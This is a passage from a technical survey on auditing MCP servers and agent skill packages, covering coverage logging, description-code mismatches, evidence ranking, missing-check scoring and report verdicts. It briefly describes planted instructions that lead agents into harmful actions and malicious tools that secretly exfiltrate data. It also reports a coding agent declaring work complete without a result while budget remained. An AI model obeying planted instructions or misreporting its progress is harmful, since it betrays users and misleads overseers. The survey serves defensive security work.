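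Koc and colleagues counted errors and missing results as "not flagged" when they calculated agreement. VirusTotal had no current result for 1,813 skills, under 3% of the collection, so counting them this way hardly changes the overlap. But a registry that treated those skills as clean would repeat the parser mistake.

### What an AI reviewer has read

A conventional scanner can list the files it parsed and the rules it applied, but an AI reviewer chooses what to open as it goes, and its final report may contain little about the code it skipped. In one example from Liang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened the AutoGPT file containing the flaw that could send a user's GitHub key to an attacker, displayed up to 200 lines, and moved on to a file about generating images. It did not report the flaw. Anyone judging coverage from a log of opened files would have counted the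 flawed file as covered.

An auditor can make the claim more precise by recording how far the reviewer got with each piece of code:

1. *Listed.* The file's name appeared in a directory listing or search result.
2. *Displayed.* Particular lines entered the model's context.
3. *Traced.* The reviewer recorded where a value in those lines came from or where it went.
4. *Decided.* The reviewer gave a conclusion about a tool or sink, with the lines that support it.

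The program that fetches files for the model can log which lines it displays. For each request, it should save the repository version, the file name, and the first and last line numbers returned. If it cuts off a long result or runs a text search, it should log only the lines the model received. It must merge overlapping ranges before calculating the percentage of a file the model has read. If the model reads lines 1 to 200 and then 150 to 300 of a 500-line file, it has read 300 different lines, or 60%.

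As with setup agents, the model's report that it has finished is unreliable, so the surrounding program should write this log. In 92 of 216 runs on the AgentXploit benchmark, Codex declared the work complete and stopped without a confirmed exploit. It still had budget left in 88 of those runs. Giving Codex four times the budget and telling it to keep going raised its success rate from 38.4% to 45.8%.

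Measuring coverage by the percentage of lines read gives a help message the same weight as a command runner. A reviewer might read 90% of the lines and still skip two of the five places where a server runs commands. The auditor should therefore also use a conventional scanner to list every tool registration and sink, and calculate the share for which the reviewer reached a decision. The scanner may miss custom code, so the reviewer should be able to add to the list.

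AgentXploit's analysis agent keeps similar records. It works through a queue of questions and saves code locations, data routes and unresolved links in a report outside the model's context. If the budget runs out, another auditor can continue from the unfinished entries.

Even a complete reading log cannot show that the model understood the code. Lv and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, to find 20 known OpenClaw flaws. It found none in one run and two in each of two others. AgentLens found 15 with the same model by giving it a structured workflow and running the agent. An auditor can check a reviewer's reading more directly by planting known flaws in a copy of the repository and counting how many the reviewer reports in the lines logged as displayed.

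## What projects declare about themselves and how far to trust it

When tracing the code takes too long or leaves questions open, an auditor can turn to what developers write about their own software. This declared evidence includes tool names and descriptions, input schemas, package manifests and README text. It is easy to collect, and many repositories that cannot be run still have some. But its reliability depends on the developer's accuracy and honesty. The Model Context Protocol has no mechanism for checking a tool's description against its code, and a developer who changes the code can leave the old description in place.

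### Four forms of declaration

The most useful declaration is the tool list that a running server returns. It contains the exact names, descriptions and schemas that a model would receive for the version and settings under test. The list shows what the developer tells the model, but not whether it is true.

Tool registrations are the places in source code where the developer declares each tool's name, description and inputs. Static analysis can find a registration, but the text in it is still the developer's declaration. For example, a scanner can establish that a developer registered a tool as "search local files", but the auditor has to examine the function behind the registration to learn whether the tool does anything else. An auditor who treats the description as static evidence of what the tool does gives the developer's claim too much weight.

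Python developers may write a tool's description in its registration or let the MCP software kit copy it from the docstring, an explanatory note at the top of the function. Some servers assemble their tool list only at runtime, so the code may not contain a complete list. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports a test of one extraction tool on 100 MCP projects. It found 94% of the 321 tools in the Python projects and all 309 in the JavaScript and TypeScript ones, but 27 of its 336 JavaScript and TypeScript entries (8%) were false, mostly because helper functions can look like tools. The researchers checked the results by setting the projects up, so accuracy could be lower for projects that won't start.

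Tool specifications can also be extracted from source code at scale. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a collection of 1,328,233 of them from 17 marketplaces.

Package manifests rank third. A file such as `package.json` gives the project's name, start command and dependencies. A database library among the dependencies suggests database access, but not which tool uses it. The manifest also may not determine which code a user will install. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of skill packages and found 2,871 that declared dependencies, of which 2,830 had at least one dependency with no fixed version.

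README text is the weakest form of self-declaration. It may describe planned features or an older version, and it often doesn't connect a capability to a particular tool.

### SandScope's fallback

Tan and colleagues used several of these forms in their study of 100 popular MCP repositories. SandScope recorded the tool list of each server it could start and searched the code of the others for registrations. If it found none, it kept the README and repository details as background and counted no tools.

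| Best source available | Repositories | Tools | Tools with a description | Tools with a sensitive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list from a running server | 35 | 539 | 539 | 418 (77.6%) |
| Registrations in the code | 36 | 588 | 377 | 468 (79.6%) |
| General text only | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing usable | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,127 | 916 | 886 (78.6%) |

The fallback raised the number of repositories with information about individual tools from 35 to 71. The added information was poorer, because 211 of the 588 extra tools came without a description and could be judged by little more than their names and inputs. For the remaining 29 repositories, a count of zero means that SandScope recovered no tools, but some may still have them.

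### What capability labels can distinguish

SandScope gives each tool one or more capability labels, which are tags for what the tool can touch:

| Label | Tools | Share of 1,127 |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | 500 | 44% |
| Browser automation | 348 | 31% |
| Cloud or online service | 209 | 19% |
| File system | 204 | 18% |
| Code repository | 198 | 18% |
| Database | 196 | 17% |
| Credentials or secrets | 94 | 8% |
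| Shell or process execution | 62 | 6% |
| Unknown or benign | 241 | 21% |

A tool counts as sensitive if it has any of the first eight labels, but this doesn't make it vulnerable. A weather tool, for instance, needs network access to do its job.

The combined sensitive category covers 886 of the 1,127 tools, so a registry that sent every sensitive tool to a human reviewer would save only a fifth of the work. The share of sensitive tools is also similar in the repositories that ran (77.6%) and those that didn't (79.6%). The narrower labels are more useful. Only 62 tools appear able to run commands, and a small team could read the code for all of them.

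The "unknown or benign" label combines tools that look harmless with tools that SandScope couldn't classify. A tool with a vague name and no description could get the same label as a calculator. An auditor should separate the two groups and mark the unclassified tools as undetermined.

Sorting whole servers by their main purpose can also hide some of their capabilities. Huang and colleagues had a language model sort 4,806 servers this way and separately flag any that appeared to handle files. Of the 2,131 flagged servers, 787 (37%) were outside the file-system category. Many had ordinary reasons to use files, such as saving an agent's notes, so Huang and colleagues treat the mismatch only as a rough screening signal. Still, a company that restricted file access only for servers in that category would miss more than a third of those that appear to handle files.

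### Declared and observed network use

Tan and colleagues also compared declarations with behaviour in the 33 repositories that completed SandScope's deeper pass. They counted a repository as declaring network use if at least one of its tools appeared able to contact an outside service, and as showing network use if the run produced some sign of it, such as a blocked connection or an outbound request mentioned in a tool's output.

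| | Network use observed | Not observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Not declared | 4 | 10 | 14 |

SandScope observed network use in 5 of the 19 repositories that declared it (26%) and 4 of the 14 that did not (29%). In this sample, declaring network use did not predict whether SandScope observed it.

The sample is too small to show that declarations are useless. The 95% intervals are about 12–49% for repositories that declared network use and 12–55% for the others, so a large difference in either direction is possible. Many declared functions also never ran, because SandScope skipped risky tools and used only simple inputs. Tan and colleagues therefore treat the 14 declared-only cases as unexercised capabilities rather than false declarations.

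The four repositories with undeclared network use are harder to explain this way, because a skipped function can't produce a connection. In one of them, SandScope invoked a desktop configuration tool whose metadata gave no sign of network access, and the monitor recorded blocked connections to an external host that provides browser support. The connections may have been innocent, but an auditor who relied on the metadata would have classed the tool as offline. It makes sense to test for any capability a project declares, but a missing declaration is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

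### Three reasons for a mismatch

An auditor who finds a mismatch should first rule out a mistake in the audit. Tan and colleagues note that SandScope may have missed a registration or mislabelled a tool in the four undeclared cases. If the mismatch remains, there are three main explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexercised capability | A tool for posting messages makes no connection during the test | The code contains the request, and a call with a test account or mocked service triggers it |
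| Incomplete description | A spreadsheet tool checks for updates online but its description omits this | The project's history shows that the developer added the check later, or the README mentions it |
| Deception | A file converter secretly uploads unrelated documents | The code disguises the destination, collects data the task doesn't need, or behaves differently under test |

Testing and reading the code can usually identify an unexercised capability. Telling an incomplete description from a deceptive one is much harder, because a careless developer and a dishonest one can publish the same description with the same code. The project's history and the maintainer's response to a report may help distinguish the two.

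The rest of the repository can also explain behaviour that looks strange in isolation. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 pairs, each consisting of a repository and a skill that scanners had flagged. They checked whether each skill fitted the repository's documentation and code, and considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

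This suggests that many alerts come from judging a skill without its context. But the other 2,872 may still be unsafe, because an attacker can write a README that matches a malicious skill. A project's age and popularity can also mislead. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 skills listed in public indexes. The attacker would inherit the original developer's reputation.

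### Comparing descriptions with code

DCIChecker is a tool that looks for these mismatches without running the server. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a tool as inconsistent when

Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub> or Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊄ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>.

Here Φ stands for the tool's main function and Ψ for its side effects, such as changing a setting or sending data elsewhere. The tool's actual function must match the claimed one exactly, but its side effects only have to fall within those declared. If a developer warns that a tool may write a temporary file and the tool never does, the description is still consistent.

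Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven types, illustrated here with a tool for searching local files by name:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The tool also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | The developer promises cloud search, but the code searches only local files |
| Different function | The tool deletes the file |
| Ambiguous description | The description is only "Process local files" |
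| Undeclared resource use | The tool indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change | The tool alters the folder's permissions |
| Undeclared data leak | The tool uploads the search terms |

DCIChecker works in four steps:

1. *Extract the declaration.* It finds the tool's registration and records the name, description and schema.
2. *Collect the code.* It gathers the function behind the tool, the project's own functions that this one calls, up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations, such as web requests.
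3. *Ask two opposite questions.* One prompt asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent. A separate prompt asks whether they are inconsistent.
4. *Resolve disagreements.* If the answers differ, a third prompt compares the reasons given for each.

The wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 real tools with human labels, an AI reviewer asked only whether the description and code were consistent found 47% of the mismatches. When asked only whether they were inconsistent, it found all the mismatches, but 21% of its reports were wrong. The full procedure found 97%, and 96% of its reports were correct. An auditor who only asks an AI reviewer whether a description matches the code could therefore miss about half of the mismatches.

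In ordinary use, DCIChecker probably finds less than the reported 97% of mismatches. Half of the 400 test cases were tools it had flagged, but it flagged only 11% of the tools in the full study. Among the 200 unflagged test cases, reviewers found five missed mismatches, or 2.5%. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 mismatches among the 15,123 unflagged tools in the full study and found about 83% of the total, though five misses are too few for a precise estimate.

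The full study covered 19,200 tools in 2,214 Python MCP servers. No description was available to check for 2,170 of the tools (11%). DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Adjusting for false positives and false negatives suggests that about 13% of the tools with descriptions had descriptions that didn't match their code.

Overclaimed functions were the most common type, at 35% of the flagged tools. An overclaim may only waste an agent's time, but it is dangerous when the missing function is a safeguard. In one server, the developer promised that a trading tool would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order, but the code submitted the order immediately.

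Undeclared side effects made up another 25%, or about 470 tools. One tool was described as converting local PDF files to text, but its code uploaded each file to an outside service that the description didn't mention. A user could choose this tool to keep a confidential document on their own machine.

The mismatches were concentrated in 183 servers, which contained 60% of the flagged tools. In servers with several flagged tools, two-thirds of those tools shared the server's most common type of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared templates and documentation habits could produce this pattern, which would point to carelessness more often than deception.

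Scanners that look for dangerous code or instructions are a poor substitute for this comparison, because a false description may not trigger any of their rules. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches in the test set, Semgrep flagged 5, and Agent Scan, which is designed for agent software, flagged 50.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compared README or manifest text with code more broadly, across 10,240 MCP servers. Their tool, MCPDiff, rated 1,393 servers (14%) below 80% agreement. The documentation for one trading server, for example, left out the functions that submit and cancel orders. Because MCPDiff looks for hidden functions, it ignores overclaims and would miss the false promise of user approval.

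MCPDiff's 14% is not comparable with DCIChecker's 35%, because MCPDiff compares a whole project with its general documentation, while DCIChecker's figure counts any server with at least one inconsistent tool. An omission from a README is also weaker evidence of concealment, since developers rarely intend a README to list every function.

A tool can match its description and still have a serious flaw. The `git_add` tool in MCP's reference Git server staged files as described, but it also accepted files outside the repository. Huang and colleagues point out that saying a tool stages local files doesn't specify which directories it may use. To infer this, they give most weight to launch settings, documented workspace folders and the developer's path checks. They treat a tool's name as weak evidence.

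### Undeclared authority in skill packages

Skill authors can declare tools in the optional `allowed-tools` field at the top of `SKILL.md`. The field doesn't limit the skill to those tools, although it looks like a list of permissions. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without asking the user for confirmation, and all other tools remain available. Authors also can't use the field to declare access to credentials or environment variables.

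Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. A language model read each package and inferred what the skill could do. About half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, 31% to send data over the network, and 13% to read credentials. 4,431 skills (70%) had at least one capability that the researchers considered elevated.

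Only 770 skills declared any tools, while 4,431 had elevated capabilities. At least 3,661 skills, or 58% of the sample, therefore had an elevated capability but declared no tools.

For the 770 that did declare tools, Pandey and colleagues compared the declarations with the inferred capabilities. They used only the five classes of capability that the field can express:

| Declaration | Skills | Share of 770 |
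|---|---|---|
| Matched the inferred capabilities | 166 | 22% |
| Listed too little | 300 | 39% |
| Listed too much | 147 | 19% |
| Listed too little in one class and too much in another | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 declarations (59%) left something out, most often shell or network access. Earlier studies of phone apps found the opposite problem, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app couldn't use a permission its developer hadn't requested, but a skill can use tools its author never listed.

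Leaving a tool out may be deliberate. The Agent Skills specification defines the field as a list of tools approved in advance, not a full account of what the skill can do. An author may leave out the shell so that the user still has to confirm each command. The 304 declarations that listed too much could be more dangerous, because an unnecessary entry can remove a confirmation prompt.

Authors on ClawHub declared tools more often than those on skillsmp (in 18% of skills with a readable header, compared with 10%), but their declarations left something out more often (88%, compared with 31%). This may be because ClawHub's skills contain more code to describe. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of them, compared with 12% to 16% in three other collections, though skillsmp was not one of these.

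The accuracy figures depend on a language model's judgement of each package. Metano Labs, which employs three of the researchers, built the scanner and keeps its prompts private, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner. Test runs gave the figures some support. When an agent ran the skills that had declarations, 91 used at least one comparable capability, and 54 of those used one that their authors had not declared. But most skills were not compared with a run without the skill loaded, so the agent itself may have caused some of this activity.

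The count of 770 doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because it only requires reading the field. The other 87% of skills with a readable header have no list of tools, so an auditor has to infer each skill's authority from its instructions and scripts.

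## Combining unequal evidence and reporting what is undetermined

For a single tool, an auditor may have to reach one verdict from the developer's description, a scanner's findings and the record of a partial test run. Which of these is the strongest evidence depends on the property under test, so the auditor cannot rely on one fixed ranking for every property.

### Why the evidence doesn't form one ladder

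Two recent systems rank source code and test runs in opposite orders. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well a released version of an agent is built for safety and reliability. It gives documentation a credit of 0.50, source code 0.70, the developer's own test runs 0.85 and tests in the assessor's sandbox 1.00. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) decides whether to admit a tool before anyone uses it. It also starts with descriptions, but it adds source analysis last, after test runs, as the richest evidence.

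Both orders are reasonable because AgentStripes ranks evidence by how firmly it supports a claim, while ToolGuardian ranks it by how much behaviour it can reveal. A run shows real effects, but only on the few paths the test reached, whereas source code shows many more paths, some of which may never be executed in practice.

In MCP's reference servers, running the code proved the leak through `git_add`, while the Filesystem server's weak path check was easier to spot by reading the code.

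A run cannot show which files the developer meant the tool to open, so the `git_add` verdict also depended on descriptions, even though they seem like the weakest kind of evidence.

Naik and colleagues make an exception to their ranking. Running a project cannot show that it pins its dependency versions, documents its releases or offers a way to report security problems, so they raise the credit for code evidence on these three capabilities to 0.90.

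Because their scale combines ratings and unequal evidence into one number, a documented but unverified safeguard can outscore one that appears in the code. The score for a capability is its rating, from 0 to 3, divided by 3 and multiplied by the credit for its evidence level. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate safeguard that appears in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues describe the credits as uncalibrated conventions, and publish the ratings and evidence levels separately beside the score.

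### Matching the evidence to the property

Yang and colleagues, who developed Tencent's audit framework, propose a more useful rule, the evidence sufficiency principle. An assessment is valid "only if the evidence it produces is sufficient to establish the security property". They distinguish four kinds of evidence: a known signature, such as a vulnerable version number; reasoning about code or text; behaviour during a live interaction; and statistics from many trials. Running a method for longer doesn't help if it produces the wrong kind of evidence for the property being assessed.

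An auditor can determine whether a project fixes the exact version of every dependency by reading all of its dependency files. Running the installation shows only which versions were installed that day, and these could be the same even if the project fixes none. Relevant files can be easy to miss. Naik and colleagues, for example, had to amend their method to count version files in subfolders.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent will follow a planted instruction to take a harmful action. The code may contain a step that requires the user's approval, but a setting could switch that step off in production. Whether the agent attempts the action also depends on its model. The auditor can only find out by running the agent, and a single run isn't enough. Naik and colleagues require at least 20 attack cases that the developer has not seen, each run at least five times. The agent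 fails if any run leads to a harmful action.

The principle works better for individual properties than for whole categories of software. Yang and colleagues assign one kind of evidence to each layer of an AI system, and for MCP servers and skill packages they choose reasoning about code and text. But a single server can require both reading and running the code. An auditor can check whether the server pins its dependencies by reading its code, but has to run it to confirm a leak.

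The framework's scanner for AI infrastructure, such as model servers, also shows why findings should be labelled by the type of evidence behind them. Of the scanner's 1,443 vulnerability rules, 87 have no version condition, so they raise an alert as soon as the scanner recognises the software. Other rules do the same if the scanner cannot read the version. Yang and colleagues accept these alerts to avoid missing a real problem, but label them "inferred" so that users can distinguish them from exposures the scanner has verified with a request.

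### How more evidence lowered ToolGuardian's score

Ravindran and Deochake tested how a policy's decisions change as it receives more evidence. They wrote the policy in answer set programming, a form of logic programming where a solver derives decisions from explicit rules. For example, a rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can trace which rule produced it.

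The test set had eight harmless MCP-style tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original functions and descriptions but also did harm, such as sending database records to an outside server or deleting items from a GitHub project.

The researchers first gave the policy only descriptions. They then added system-call traces, which record a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. After that they added mock execution, in which the tools ran with imitation services while the system recorded their effects, and finally source analysis.

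| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.56 |
| Plus system-call traces | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.77 |
| Plus mock execution | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.86 |
| Plus source analysis | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.82 |

F1 combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of malicious tools the policy rejected. It equals 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of malicious tools rejected, *FP* is the number of harmless tools rejected, and *FN* is the number of malicious tools let through.

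The policy could not separate the two groups using descriptions alone, which isn't surprising because the malicious variants had kept their harmless descriptions. It rejected five tools from each group, and rejecting all 16 would have given a higher F1 of 0.67.

System-call traces raised F1 to 0.77 only because the policy no longer rejected harmless tools. It rejected no more malicious tools than before, but it now restricted or warned about three that it had previously admitted freely.

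Source analysis then exposed one more malicious tool, but it also led the policy to reject two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller whose code could start processes, execute other code and capture the screen. The policy rejected it because of these capabilities. They would be alarming in a weather tool, but a terminal controller needs at least some of them.

Source analysis may have improved the decisions even though F1 fell, because F1 gives a missed malicious tool the same weight as a wrongly rejected harmless one. Suppose a registry considers a miss *c* times as bad as a false rejection. The policy's weighted errors then total 2*c* without source analysis (two misses) and *c* + 2 with it (one miss and two false rejections). Source analysis is worthwhile whenever *c* is greater than 2, and many registries would set it higher.

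F1 also doesn't show how the policy affected the harmless tools it let through, because admission with restrictions counts as admission. At the highest F1, the policy restricted all eight harmless tools. The two malicious tools it missed also received only a restriction or a warning, so its decisions did little to distinguish them from the harmless ones.

Other policies led to different decisions from the same facts. With all the evidence available, a policy that added up risk scores rejected all eight malicious tools, but also five of the harmless ones. A language model given only the descriptions rejected nothing and issued five warnings. An audit report should therefore record the evidence separately from the verdict, so that a reader with a different tolerance for risk can decide differently.

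Sixteen tools are too few to rank the evidence levels reliably. The policy classified 14 correctly before source analysis (95% interval about 64% to 97%) and 13 afterwards (about 57% to 93%), and these intervals largely overlap. It rejected none of the eight harmless tools, but its actual false rejection rate could still be as high as about 31%. The eight malicious tools were also not very varied, since three were variants of the same GitHub tool.

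The even split between harmless and malicious tools is another problem for a registry, where malicious tools may be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tools are malicious. At the rates measured with source analysis, the policy would catch about 88 of them and reject 2,475 harmless tools, or 28 false rejections for every correct one. Such a registry could use source analysis to choose tools for further testing, but shouldn't automatically reject the tools it flags.

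### How missing files changed AgentStripes levels

Naik and colleagues show how much a verdict can depend on which files the auditor reads. They applied AgentStripes to 30 popular Python agent repositories without running any of them. The method rates 40 capabilities of each release and uses the ratings to assign a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". A poor rating on any of nine "gate" capabilities limits the level, however high the total score. Levels above two require evidence from runs, so no repository in this study could exceed two stripes.

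Three language-model judges rated each repository from a dossier of code and documentation, limited to 90,000 characters. The median dossier covered 11 files, while the median agent folder contained more than 130. The judges were instructed to abstain if the answer might be in a file outside the dossier.

Eighteen repositories received a level, 17 at one stripe and one at two stripes. The other 12 were undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. In total, 22 gate ratings were missing. In every case, the material the judges said they needed was in the repository but not in the dossier. For 19 ratings, it was a code or data file, such as the one that sets an agent's step limit. For the other three, it was part of a README that the software had cut off after 6,000 characters.

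The nine repositories between zero and one stripe had not failed any basic requirement. Naik and colleagues published the full range for each but used its lower end as the headline result, so anyone who read only the headline would find nine repositories at zero. If the method had ignored missing gate ratings, 11 of the 30 headline levels would have changed, and only one repository would have been at zero. Naik and colleagues therefore say nobody should report a level without its range.

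They also tested whether the levels were repeatable. When a fresh panel of judges received the same dossiers, 27 of 30 repositories kept their level. In another comparison, a software update had changed most of the dossiers, and only 11 of 22 repositories kept their level. The judges changed in that comparison too, but since new judges alone had made little difference, the changed dossiers were probably the main cause of the different levels.

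The individual ratings were much more stable than the levels. Where both panels rated a capability, they gave the same rating 91% of the time with unchanged dossiers and 84% of the time with the updated ones. The levels changed mainly because one panel had a rating that the other lacked, which a test of agreement between ratings alone would not have detected.

All the judges were Claude models and no human rated the repositories, so the judges' agreement shows that they were consistent, but not that they were accurate. Naik and colleagues also revised their rules after seeing results from the same 30 repositories. These limits matter less for the finding about missing files, because anyone can check whether a dossier contains a particular file.

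An auditor could avoid many of the gaps by letting the judges request files. Naik and colleagues also plan to record why a rating is missing. They will leave the rating undetermined if the material exists but the judges did not see it, and record a failure if their tools search the release and don't find the safeguard. The second rule is safe only if the search can recognise every form of the safeguard, since it might miss a developer's custom version.

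### What happens when an average leaves out missing checks

Scorecard, an automated tool from OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation), handles missing answers on a much larger scale. It checks repositories for security practices such as code review, signed releases and fixed dependency versions. Each check returns a score from 0 to 10, or −1 if the result is inconclusive, meaning that the check could not retrieve reliable information (pkg.go.dev code documentation, 2025). An inconclusive result is therefore distinct from a score of 0, which means that the project did badly on the check.

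Scorecard also calculates a weighted average, in which checks have a weight of 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. In one result that OpenSSF (2026) published in April, 17 of 18 checks had a score. The other check, for signed releases, returned −1 because the project had no releases. The published average was 5.4, which matches the weighted average of the 17 scored checks. The average would have been 5.0 if the missing check had counted as 0, and 5.7 if it had counted as 10.

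Leaving a check out has the same effect as giving it the average score of all the others. One missing check makes little difference, but many repositories have several. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, collected Scorecard results for about 147,000 repositories of npm packages. These five checks were often inconclusive:

| Check | Weight | Repositories with −1 |
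|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | 7.5 | 97.7% |
| Automated package publishing | 5 | 97.4% |
| Limited permissions for automated workflows | 7.5 | 74.4% |
| No dangerous workflow patterns | 10 | 73.2% |
| Fixed dependency versions | 5 | 72.2% |

Together, the five checks carry a third of the total weight of all 18. A repository that lacked all five and averaged 6 on the rest would receive a 6. Its score would be 4.0 if the missing checks all counted as 0, and 7.3 if they all counted as 10.

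Zahan and Williams found that a value of −1 could mean either that a project had not adopted a practice or that the check had crashed. Earlier versions of Scorecard gave a full 10 for workflow permissions, workflow patterns and dependency versions even if a repository had no workflows or dependency information to inspect. Later versions gave no score in these cases, so a repository's result could change between versions even if the repository had not.

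An auditor should distinguish between safeguards that are absent, those that nobody could assess, and those that the project doesn't need. For example, an agent that cannot execute code doesn't need a sandbox for generated code. Naik and colleagues leave unneeded safeguards out of the score and the gates, which is reasonable because the omission doesn't hide a possible failure.

One simple improvement is to publish the share of missing checks next to the average score. Kalu, Rattan and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, did this for 5,937 research software repositories and 2,575 Apache Software Foundation repositories. The research projects had a median score of 2.9 with a median of 22% of checks missing, while the Apache projects had a median score of 3.9 with 28% missing. Kalu and colleagues conclude that missing checks alone do not explain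 the research projects' lower scores. Two projects can lack the same number of checks but different ones, so the auditor should also list which checks are missing.

Another option is to publish a range. Naik and colleagues calculate one score that leaves out missing ratings and another that counts them as 0, and treat the higher figure as an upper bound. The true score could be higher, because an unrated capability might have scored above the average of the rated ones. In the OpenSSF example, leaving out the missing check gives 5.4, but the highest possible score is 5.7.

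Even a complete average doesn't show which practices a project follows, as OpenSSF warns, so a user who needs to know whether a tool can leak files needs a separate verdict on that.

### Choosing a verdict

Four verdicts are enough for most security properties:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A stated test reproduced the harmful effect |
| Candidate | The evidence points to a flaw, but no run has reproduced the harm |
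| Not observed | A suitable check covered the relevant code or behaviour and found no sign of the flaw |
| Undetermined | The evidence cannot support any of the other verdicts |

A verdict of "not observed" requires proof that the check reached the right place, and it applies only to the inputs tested. Without that proof, the verdict is "undetermined."

When the evidence conflicts, a reproduced harm outweighs a clean scan or a reassuring description. A clean run rules out a candidate only if the attack reached the flagged code and the record shows what stopped it. A developer's promise can help define what would count as harm, but it cannot establish that a tool is safe.

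Agreement adds little if the sources aren't independent, as when the same developer wrote both the README and the tool description.

An auditor can establish some facts without running the repository, such as a missing version number in a dependency file, and can state them outright. Any flaw that might result, such as the installation of a compromised library, remains a candidate until a test reproduces the harm.

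### A report format

A useful report has one entry for each property, with these fields:

- *Property.* A specific statement that a test could support or contradict. "The export tool can write outside its folder" is better than "file security".
- *Evidence type.* Runtime, static or declared, with a note of what the auditor examined.
- *Stage reached.* The last stage of running that the program passed, from catalogued to risky behaviour exercised.
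- *Verdict.* One of the four verdicts, with the reason for it.
- *Commit and date.* The exact version of the code and the day of the test.

Consider an invented MCP server called `team-notes`, which stores a company's notes in a private database. The auditor installs it with a fake database password. The server builds, but it exits at startup because it cannot connect to the database. All the entries share the same commit (`4f2c91a`), date (1 December 2026) and stage reached (built), so the report can give these once, above the table:

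| Property | Evidence type | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server writes its database password to a log | Runtime | Confirmed | The fake password appeared in the error log after the failed connection |
| `export_note` can write outside its export folder | Static | Candidate | A file name from the tool call reaches the write operation with no visible check |
| The repository contains an access key | Static | Not observed | A scanner read all 86 files and found no key in a format it recognises |
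| `search_notes` can return another user's notes | Static and declared | Undetermined | The README promises separate access for each user, but the rules are in the private database |
| `share_note` sends notes to an undeclared host | Static and declared | Undetermined | The description names one host, but the code takes the address from a setting that the auditor does not have |

The failed startup still produced a confirmed finding, a leaked password, because the server's error handling ran before it exited. Recording only "failed to run" would have left out this finding, while recording only "one confirmed flaw" might have led a reader to assume that the other four properties were safe.

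The auditor can also use these reasons to decide what to do next. To test `export_note`, the auditor could connect the server to an empty local database and request a file name that leads outside the export folder. Testing `search_notes` would require a copy of the company's access rules or a test account on the real system, because an empty database would lack those rules.

Readers can use the commit and date to tell whether a verdict has expired. Under the rules of Naik and colleagues, a result applies only to the version assessed and expires when the project publishes a new release. Ratings from runs that depend on a hosted model also expire when that model changes, even if the agent's code stays the same. Any result more than 12 months old needs a new assessment before reuse.

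## Estimating risk among repositories that were never run

An audit can leave a single repository undetermined, but a registry or researcher often wants one figure for a whole collection, including the repositories that nobody could test. In SandScope's deeper pass, Tan and colleagues tested 33 of their 100 popular repositories and recorded at least one witness in 12 of them (36.4%). The other 67 gave no result. In this section, a SandScope repository is "positive" if it has at least one witness.

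Applying the 36.4% to all 100 repositories assumes that the 67 that were not run would test positive as often as the 33 that were. If they wouldn't, the figure has selection bias, which is error caused by differences between the repositories that run and those that don't.

### Why the untested repositories may differ

Survey researchers have the same problem with people who don't answer. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, a study of non-response to the 1980 General Social Survey, explains that the bias is serious only when many people are missing and they differ greatly from those who answered. For an audit, the relation is

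bias = share untested × (rate among tested − rate among untested).

If 60% of SandScope's 67 untested repositories would have tested positive, the overall rate would be 52%, and the bias in the 36.4% estimate would be 0.67 × (36.4 − 60), or about −16 percentage points. The auditor can't correct the estimate with this formula alone, because it requires knowing what share of the untested repositories would have tested positive.

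There are good reasons to expect a higher rate of security flaws among repositories that don't run. A neglected project may fail because its libraries have changed, and the same neglect may have left security flaws unfixed. Projects that can't run without private credentials may also have broader access, so they could leak more.

But the untested repositories could also be safer than the tested ones. Many of the repositories SandScope failed to run were loosely related projects, some of which may contain no working tool. A server may also fail to start because a careful developer made it check its settings first. And tools that work immediately, without an account, often read local files and settings, where SandScope plants its markers.

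The direction may also depend on the type of flaw. A server that works only through an outside service may be less likely to expose local files but more likely to expose another customer's records. An auditor therefore needs a separate estimate for each type of flaw.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can set limits on the overall rate without knowing why any repository failed. Suppose a collection has *N* repositories, of which the auditor tested *m* and found *k* positive. That leaves *N* − *m* untested. If none of these would test positive, the collection contains *k* positives. If all of them would, it contains *k* + *N* − *m*. So

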